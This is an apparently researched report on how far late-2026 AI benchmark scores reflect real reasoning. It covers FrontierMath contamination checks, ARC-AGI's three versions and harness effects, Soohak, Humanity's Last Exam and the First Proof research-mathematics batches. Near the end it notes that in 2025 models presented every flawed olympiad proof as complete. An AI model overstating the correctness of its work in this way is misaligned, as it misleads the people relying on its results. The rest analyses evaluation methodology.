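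Only 12 of the 350 questions are public. Testing a model on the rest means sending them to a company's computers, which could cause a leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how, to guard against this, the team ran DeepSeek-V3.2 at a separate hosting company instead of through its developer.

### OpenAI's access and the held-out problems

One developer, OpenAI, has seen most of the questions. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI has all 300 problem statements and all but about 50 of the solutions. For Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI has withheld the other 20. Many contributors did not know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have told them more systematically.

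Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but they can compare an OpenAI model's scores on the problems OpenAI has and on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 38% of Tier 4 overall. The model solved 11 of the 20 held-out problems (55%) and 7 of the 28 that OpenAI has (25%). If training on the solutions had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI has.

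If access made no difference and the 18 solved problems fell at random among the 48, an average of 7.5 of them would be held-out problems. There would be 11 or more held-out problems among the 18 about 3.5% of the time, and four or fewer about 3.3% of the time. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, would therefore occur about 7% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so Epoch AI reports that the difference is not significant. The result is borderline, since a cruder approximate test gives about 3%.

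The comparison is good evidence against a large benefit from memorised solutions on Tier 4, though it would be misleading if the held-out problems happened to be easier. It doesn't suggest that access to solutions hurts performance. On Tiers 1–3 the gap was reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. That difference isn't significant either, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +25 points, so access could still give a substantial advantage.

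If OpenAI had studied its share of the problems to learn what Epoch AI's authors like to ask, and then trained on similar material, its models would improve on the held-out problems too, so this kind of comparison could not detect the benefit. The best evidence on this comes from other companies, most of which have only the 12 public examples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, so a model can do very well without OpenAI's access.

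### What made problems hard for Deep Think

It is easier to establish whether models can answer unseen questions than how they do it. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* (October 2025) studied one model in detail. Google commissioned the study, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. The model was the public variant of the system that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Four evaluators entered all 350 problems by hand in the Gemini app, where the model could run code and search the web. The model scored 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time.

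The problem writers had rated the Tier 1–3 problems from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity they required. Epoch AI calculated how each rating correlated with Deep Think's success. The correlation was −0.22 for background knowledge and −0.24 for precision, so the model tended to do worse when a problem required more of either. For creativity it was −0.09, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 7% of the time. Most other models Epoch AI had tested showed the same pattern. However, none of these correlations is strong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, about 6% for precision and under 1% for creativity.

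From this, Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think's improvement came mainly from broader mathematical knowledge and more accurate calculation. The experts' comments on individual problems fit that account. Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem by Jonathan Novak, who said that its approach was identical to the one he had in mind, and that a large class of problems can be solved with essentially the same argument. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, wrote two new problems in the style of Tier 4. The model solved one by connecting it to known techniques and failed on the other, which Romik thought required more original thinking. Yet o3-mini, an older and generally weaker model, had solved that problem.

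Epoch AI also tried a 2024 IMO problem that requires hardly any background knowledge. A snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it returns to the top but remembers what it has seen. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

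Going straight down one column after another could take 2,023 attempts, but three are always enough. The snail first walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so the snail only has to get around the monster, on the left or the right, and re-enter the column one row below it. The single monster in the third row can block only one of these two routes. (If the first monster is at the edge of the grid, a staircase-shaped path solves the problem.)

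In ten tries, Deep Think never found a strategy that works in three attempts, even though people had published solutions before its training cutoff. Four times it answered 2,022 attempts, one fewer than the obvious strategy needs. Another four times it gave the correct answer, 3, but each time with a completely wrong argument, so scoring only the final answers would have given it 40%.

### Knowledge as a substitute for creativity

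Given these results, some FrontierMath problems may require creativity from people but not from a model that has read the relevant paper. Epoch AI calls background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible", because someone who knows more of the earlier work has less to invent.

Its main example is a variant of a public sample problem about stack-sorting, a procedure that puts numbers on a pile as they arrive. Before a number goes on, any smaller numbers at the top of the pile move to the output. After the last number goes on, the whole pile moves to the output from the top down. For example, if the numbers arrive in the order 2, 3, 1, the 2 goes on the pile and moves off when the 3 arrives. The 1 goes on top of the 3, and emptying the pile gives 1 and then 3. The output is 2, 1, 3, which is not fully sorted. The drop from 2 to 1 is called a descent, and the problem concerns the descents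 that remain after sorting.

A solver has to recognise the procedure from its description. After that, a simple calculation with a formula that Colin Defant published in 2020 gives the answer. Anyone who does not know the formula has to derive it, which is the creative part. In one run Deep Think recalled the formula but credited the wrong paper. In other runs it tried to start from scratch, and succeeded only when it calculated the quantity for short sequences and guessed the general rule. For instance, the outputs contain 1 descent in total over the 6 possible orders of three numbers, and 10 over the 24 orders of four. With enough values like these, a model can find a formula without understanding why it holds. Epoch AI designs the private problems to resist this strategy, but notes that models can be quite good at it.

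Authors cannot always tell when their problems have such a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, and a preliminary analysis indicated that it had found a 2011 preprint and so skipped much of the intended work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author did not know of the preprint. In another case, a contributor believed that a formula he relied on was not in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

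Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) suggests that this effect is measurable. It pooled more than 100 runs by many models on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3. In 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. GPT-5, which had no search tool, solved only one such problem in 32 runs. The two systems differed in other ways, but Epoch AI considers web search the obvious explanation, because some problems depend on adapting obscure results.

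From its author's point of view, solving the Tier 4 problem required weeks of original work, but GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did much of it by applying a known result. That still takes skill, since no FrontierMath question can be answered by a simple search, and Epoch AI remarks that most human mathematical reasoning may work this way. But a FrontierMath score gives little idea of how a model would do in areas where few relevant results have been published.

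### How reliable the creativity ratings are

The correlation with creativity may also be weak simply because the creativity ratings are poor. Authors can judge background knowledge by whether a problem uses undergraduate, graduate or research-level material. They have no similar standard for creativity, so one author might give a 3 to a problem that another would give a 5. Random disagreement of this kind pulls any correlation towards zero.

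A standard formula gives the observed correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between problems. (Unreliability in the model's results also lowers the correlation, but by the same factor for every rating.) If creativity really mattered as much as background knowledge, the creativity ratings would have to be only about a sixth as reliable as the background ratings to produce this gap by themselves, since (0.09/0.22)² ≈ 0.17. That would be a big difference between two ratings by the same people. Poor ratings could easily explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

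If nearly all the problem writers set out to write creative problems, their creativity ratings would cluster at the top of the scale and vary too little to correlate with anything. Problems that require a clever idea may also require less background, so that an advantage in knowledge would hide a weakness in creativity. The study also used the original version of FrontierMath, which had errors in a large share of its problems. Mistakes in the answer key are probably most common where the calculations are long and delicate. A model that solved such a problem correctly would have been marked wrong, which would make precision look harder for models than it is.

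The correlations are therefore weak evidence on their own. The stack-sorting formula and the forgotten slides support the idea more directly, because in both cases the step that the model didn't have to invent can be identified. They also suggest that an author's rating can be quite accurate for people and still be a poor guide to models. To test this, Epoch AI could ask several specialists to rate each corrected problem independently, search the literature thoroughly for shortcuts, and check whether models do worse on creative problems where no shortcut is found.

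### From 5% to saturation

The table gives scores on Tier 4's private problems. The early scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and its other reports on the original version, and the later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The problem counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Original | 10% | 5 of 48 |
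| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | 34 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Some of the jump in the middle of the table is due to corrections to the benchmark. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. OpenAI later found more errors than expected, according to 量子位, and Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. The final figure was 42%. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected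 12 and removed 7.

A faulty problem usually lowers a score, because correct reasoning leads to an answer that doesn't match the key. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 original problems, or 38%. If all 19 faulty problems were private and it got no credit for any of them, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. That is an extreme case, since a model can sometimes work out what the author meant. The faults could have lowered the score by anywhere from nothing to 24 points, and measuring their effect would require running the same model on both versions. Without that, comparing 38% with 83% exaggerates the progress to an unknown degree.

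Errors in the benchmark can also provide evidence about memorisation. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of one public problem and noticed that several models had been correctly answering the misprinted version. A model that had memorised the published answer would not have done that. Epoch AI could also test for memorisation by checking whether OpenAI's models ever reproduced any of the old faulty answers that OpenAI possessed.

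The correction does not account for most of the rise. By October 2025, models had solved only nine Tier 4 problems across all runs, so at least 31 of the 40 problems GPT-6 Astra solved were ones no model had solved by then. At least 19 of those 31 had needed no correction. In its 2025 analysis of Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI had proposed treating solutions to previously unsolved problems as a real advance in capability, rather than greater reliability on problems already within reach.

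OpenAI's access cannot explain the result either, assuming it has not since received the 20 problems that Epoch AI held back from the original 48. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed were among those 20, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the other 13.

In September 2026 Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models. Astra had just solved the last problem that no model had solved. According to 量子位, the problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was fairly close to his own. His comment is useful evidence about how the model worked, but it covers only one problem.

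A specialist had already solved each Tier 4 problem within weeks, mostly with techniques from an established field. This limits what full marks can show. The same model scored only 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's selection of Erdős problems with no known solution.

### How experts write such questions

People who write private questions seldom explain where their ideas come from, but Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked them in *SOOHAK*. Soohak is a collection of unpublished mathematics questions that the team assembled between August and December 2025 for a South Korean government competition between AI developers. It has an easier part, Soohak-Mini, with 702 questions, and a harder part, Challenge, with 340. The team sorted most submissions by which models got them wrong. A question generally entered Challenge only if several large open models, including DeepSeek-R1, failed to solve it.

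For Soohak-Mini, authors often remixed contest problems, keeping the central trick and changing the numbers, conditions or setting. In one published example, the task is to find f(1), where f is a polynomial that satisfies f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30. If the highest power in f were x² or above, its coefficient would have to equal twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. So f(x) = ax + b. Matching coefficients in the first equation gives a = 2a − 5 and a + b = 2b, so a and b are both 5. These values also satisfy the second equation, so f(1) = 10.

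The question was new when its author wrote it, but it can be solved by comparing leading terms and then coefficients, a standard contest method. Question writers told the team that models could often solve even remixes that didn't copy standard templates, by using more advanced mathematics than a school contestant would know. GPT-5 averaged 72% on Soohak-Mini over three attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 72%.

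Each Challenge question took a day or more to write. Some authors used questions from their own current research, whose key step combines standard facts in a way a professional could work out but no one has published as a theorem. Others built questions from obscure papers. One contributor recalled that, earlier in 2025, a single paper was sometimes enough for a hard question. As models got better at searching the literature, authors increasingly had to combine several specialised papers. GPT-5 scored 26% on the Challenge questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 30%.

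Son and colleagues infer that access to training data strongly affects which problems are hard for models. Question writers found it much easier to write a hard question when the relevant mathematics was missing from accessible papers, scattered among several or behind a paywall. A sceptic could cite this as an effect of thin coverage, and it was reported by people paid up to $3,623 a question to find the models' weaknesses. It doesn't show that models can succeed only where coverage is good, because questions built from obscure papers also tend to use more difficult mathematics, and the models tested were those of late 2025.

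Son and colleagues also gave 79 of the questions to five teams of five people, who had four and a half hours and could use the web but not AI. The best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, solved 30. A team of researchers with doctorates did worse than the two best undergraduate teams. Gemini 3 Pro solved 61%, more than the 51% that all five human teams solved between them. Son and colleagues attribute the undergraduates' lead over the researchers to the format, not to greater mathematical ability, because a time limit and a wide range of subjects favour people trained for contests. The model's score should be read with the same caution, since the model could also give every question equal effort.

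The third part of Soohak consists of 99 submissions that reviewers rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. The open model GLM-5 had the best average score, 49%, and GPT-5 scored 43%. More computing power improved results on the Challenge questions but not reliably on these. FrontierMath also unintentionally contained many faulty problems, but it required a definite answer to each, so its scores could not show whether a model had detected a flaw.

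### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam extends the same approach beyond mathematics. Long Phan, Alice Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions with short or multiple-choice answers from specialists in dozens of subjects, including the natural sciences and humanities. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models of the time had failed it. This selection partly explains why models' initial scores were low.

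This filter also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, the models would fail 19 of the 95 sound questions and would appear to fail all 5 faulty ones. Faulty questions would then make up 5 of the remaining 24, or about 21%, before any reviewer saw them. Son and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. They also cite a later project that systematically checked and revised the exam. Until developers report results on a corrected version, nobody can say how close a given score is to the highest that correct reasoning could earn.

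Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself imply that a model could do independent research or was artificial general intelligence. Current scores are another reason not to treat success on expert questions as a single ability. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% on the exam and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to OpenAI, but Astra leads by almost 10 points on FrontierMath Tier 4.

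## ARC-AGI and puzzles unlike the training data

Expert questions are flawed tests of reasoning because a model that knows an obscure formula may not need the idea a specialist would have to invent. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to remove that advantage. Its puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, require almost no knowledge, and most people can solve them without practice. Models did badly on each of the three versions at first, but by September 2026 the best model had scored at least 95% on all of them.

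### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise it by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with the chess program Deep Blue, or by adding training data. To illustrate the effect of training data, he describes a program that stores situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. Given unlimited recordings of a video game, the program could play that game well but would be useless at any other. Block's imaginary table had to contain every possible conversation, whereas Chollet's program needs only enough examples for each new case to be similar to an old one, which makes it a much more practical way to beat a test.

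Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. The formal version of the definition measures knowledge, experience and task difficulty by the length of the shortest computer programs that describe them. Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

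He doesn't present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Even someone who rejects the definition can still ask the question behind it, which is how much relevant practice a model had before it was given the fresh problem.

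### A puzzle in words

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average in the original set. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if every cell is right.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle with three-by-three grids in which each row contains one grey cell. Suppose, with colours chosen here for illustration, that in the first input-output pair the grey cell is on the left in the top row, in the centre in the middle row and on the right in the bottom row. The output rows are red, yellow and green, from top to bottom. The colour could depend on the row's place in the grid or on the position of its grey cell. In the second pair, the top row has its grey cell on the right and turns green, so the colour does not depend on the row's place.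 If the grey cells in the test grid are in the centre, the centre and on the left, from top to bottom, the answer is yellow, yellow, red.

Chollet limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It covers the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. People wrote most of them by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. Of the original 1,000 puzzles, 200 were private.

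Chollet acknowledged that he had not shown that ARC scores predict anything else, and that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He expected a program that matched people on ARC to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this highly speculative.

### Five years of version 1

Entrants quickly found some shortcuts. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the entries in that contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by similar brute force. The contests also leaked information about the private puzzles, although nobody published them. Organisers reused the same 100 puzzles in four contests and disclosed about 10,000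 scores, each of which let an entrant see whether a change to their system had helped on those puzzles.

Making language models larger did little on its own to raise ARC scores. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score stayed around 34%. Systems that adapted to each puzzle during the test then passed 50%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

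The o3 result showed that long reasoning during a test could succeed where larger models had failed. It did not show that ARC requires general reasoning, since much narrower systems have also scored well. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the benchmark, reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on version 1. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20% without any training before it was given the puzzle. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a possible reason. ARC puzzles have a very specific structure, in which the solver looks for the simplest rule that fits and there is a single correct answer.

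The expensive o3 run is also an awkward fit for Chollet's definition, which rewards efficiency. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Version 2 and the colour green

ARC Prize released version 2 of ARC-AGI in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each into the hole that matches its shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept those that at least two could solve. People succeeded in 75% of their attempts at the final puzzles. In May 2025, no model or contest entry scored above 3%.

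By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. In September 2026, OpenAI listed scores of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

ARC Prize believes that part of this progress came from familiarity with the format. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could produce this familiarity without seeing any private puzzles. A model invents puzzles in the ARC format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised on so many puzzles that most private ones are similar to one of them. Chollet's video-game program follows the same strategy, except that it stores moves, while the model learns methods of reasoning.

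The evidence that models have learned the ARC format comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits, and ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's colour codes. Even with a list of the ten colours, assigning them to digits at random would get both right only once in 90 tries, and nothing in a grid of digits suggests colours.

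The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, which has been public since 2019. But this is one excerpt from one model, and knowing the format, such as that 3 means green, does not reveal a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize says it cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate and is unsure how much it helped the model's scores.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers checked that new games differed from existing video games and from one another. They also made the 110 private games harder than the 25 public ones and unlike them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

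Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level on the first attempt. The score measures how efficiently a model learns by comparing its number of moves on each level with a human baseline, which comes from the middle of the range of people who completed the level. If the baseline is h moves and the model takes a moves, the model gets (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

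The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize used a bare harness for its official scores because a well-designed harness can contain its designer's understanding of the games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

However, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders point out that the bare harness also discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. When they changed the settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised long records, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The low scores of early 2026 therefore understated what models could do, although Sol still scored below the 48% they estimate for the average human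 tester.

### What ARC Prize verified in September 2026

ARC Prize ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games it uses for commercial models, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest $1,000, for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

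| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

ARC Prize obtained the 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. It was the best of six runs, the worst of which reached 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts it with the 62.7%, but the headline overstates the harness's role. The harness's two memory settings give no hints about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same settings on the easier public games. Most of the difference between Sol and Astra must therefore come from the model. People also remember their own thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter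 is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing companies.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Counting moves also leaves out what a model learned before the test, which Chollet's definition would include.

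Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of planned moves, in a compact shorthand of its own. In a further test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. Search programs and maze solvers are familiar methods, so this looks like recombination. But the model had to discover the game's rules before it could choose which methods to use.

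### General ability or practice

Models took about five years to approach human scores on version 1, 16 months to go from 3% to 95% on version 2, and less than six months to go from 0.5% to 99.9% on version 3. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so scores on a new version will start low even if models are becoming steadily more general. A low starting score therefore doesn't prove that high scores on the previous version were misleading.

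Chollet gives weight to both general ability and practice. *ARC-AGI-3*, which names him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems without relying on learned skills. It also argues that, unlike humans, they reason well only in subjects that their training covers and where answers can be checked. ARC Prize's September report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

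Practice on the 25 public games is a poor explanation for Astra's score. The private games are different, and a contestant quoted by ARC Prize (2026) found that results on public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. Practice on thousands of invented games is harder to rule out. OpenAI says its harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover training. Even so, a model that can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people has a fairly broad skill, however it was trained. It remains uncertain whether that skill extends beyond small, turn-based games.

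Beger and colleagues offer the less favourable interpretation that a model can solve a puzzle without having a rule it can reuse. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles from version 1 of ARC-AGI and tested whether the models could use each puzzle's rule in five other ways. For the grey-cell puzzle, a model would have to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs obey it, make up a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from coloured rows to grey cells. The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%.

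Some of this drop is expected because a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Much of the rest may be unreliability. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed every test, five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single test five times did so in 20.2%. Each test also started afresh, so a model that had written a correct program had to infer the rule again for the next test. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the only human check on the new puzzles was whether members of the research team could solve them in the ordinary way. The study is good evidence that one correct grid does not show that a model dependably grasps the rule, but much weaker evidence that the models have no reusable rule. It did not test Astra.

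### Invented languages

ARC gives examples without stating the rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described the rules of invented languages and gave no examples. They chose rules that conflict with the usual patterns of text, so a model that only reproduced familiar word sequences would fail. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated passages.

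One experiment gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the models were told to write an ordinary English story, the listed pairs made up about 2% or less of the letter pairs in a typical story. When they were told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and to write a story in it, the share rose to between 57% and 71% for the three models in the main comparison. The models saw the same pairs in both cases, so seeing them could not account for the difference, and the models were responding to what the instructions meant.

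A harder task required translation between two invented languages. In the first, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark past, present and future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A past-tense verb must change its ending from -qw to -jx, because copying -qw would put it in the future tense. The translation also required changes to vocabulary and word order. Alibaba's Qwen model, with its reasoning mode on, sometimes produced the exact answer.

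Scores fell sharply when the translation had to use digits and punctuation marks instead of letters. On a scale where 1 means the output matches the answer, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. That version had about 17 rules instead of 15, so unfamiliar symbols may not explain the whole drop. These models are also well behind those of late 2026.

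Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning, but that familiar surface forms still strongly constrain what they write. They also warn that a model can do well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Their results make ARC Prize's suspicion about familiar formats more plausible, because a model may infer a rule and still apply it better in familiar symbols. ARC Prize could measure this advantage by giving models the same private puzzles twice, once with the usual digits and once with symbols that no public ARC file uses.

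## First Proof, the Erdős problems and other research mathematics

Developers can prepare a model for olympiads or ARC-AGI by generating practice material in the same style. This is harder to do for research mathematics, because each problem comes from someone's own work and follows no set format. Research problems can also be fresh in the strictest sense, since a model cannot have had access to a proof that is unpublished or does not yet exist.

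The model may still have read most of what the solution requires. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe two problems that they discarded for this reason while preparing a test. One followed immediately from a published result, and the other followed quickly from a paper that a language model found. Similarly, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's Erdős website changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier.

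### Three batches of First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved in their own research but not published. *First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten questions in February, while the answers stayed encrypted. Companies and the public had a week to work on them. Language models collectively solved at least six, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but the organisers could not always tell how much mathematicians had helped. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had people choose the best of a few attempts to present.

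For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human input. Two or three specialists marked each anonymised solution, and a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The third batch, in October, followed a similar procedure but allowed negative marks, to give systems a reason to submit nothing if they had no proof.

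| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Referees, four grades | Referees, scores from −1 to 1 |
| OpenAI's model alone | No official score | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 for $117 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 for $36 |
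| ProofCouncil harness | No official score | 6 for $3,186 | 9 for $1,888 |
| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

Academics built ProofCouncil, a harness that calls several models many times on each problem. In the second batch, technical errors at OpenAI prevented it from submitting anything for one problem, which the organisers think it would plausibly have solved. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the harness's cost at about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. By October the harness cost 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and solved two more problems. Better organisation of the model calls may not explain all of that lead, since First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists a more expensive version of Astra and three models from other developers among the harness's components.

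With only ten problems per batch, the scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 7 out of 10 is about 35% to 93%, which includes the 50% that GPT-5.5 Pro scored in June. The problems and the marking had also changed. The rise from five to seven is therefore weak evidence of progress by itself, although it is consistent with every other mathematics test of 2026.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web during the third batch. The solutions were not online, so this did not invalidate the test, but these systems could look up known methods that they did not recall. The paper also reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. If a wrong proof loses as many marks as a correct one earns, submitting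 a proof raises the expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. In spring 2025, by contrast, models had presented every flawed olympiad proof as complete.

The fifth system used the open model Kimi K3, and all its solutions contained major errors, according to First Proof (2026).

### What the referees thought was original

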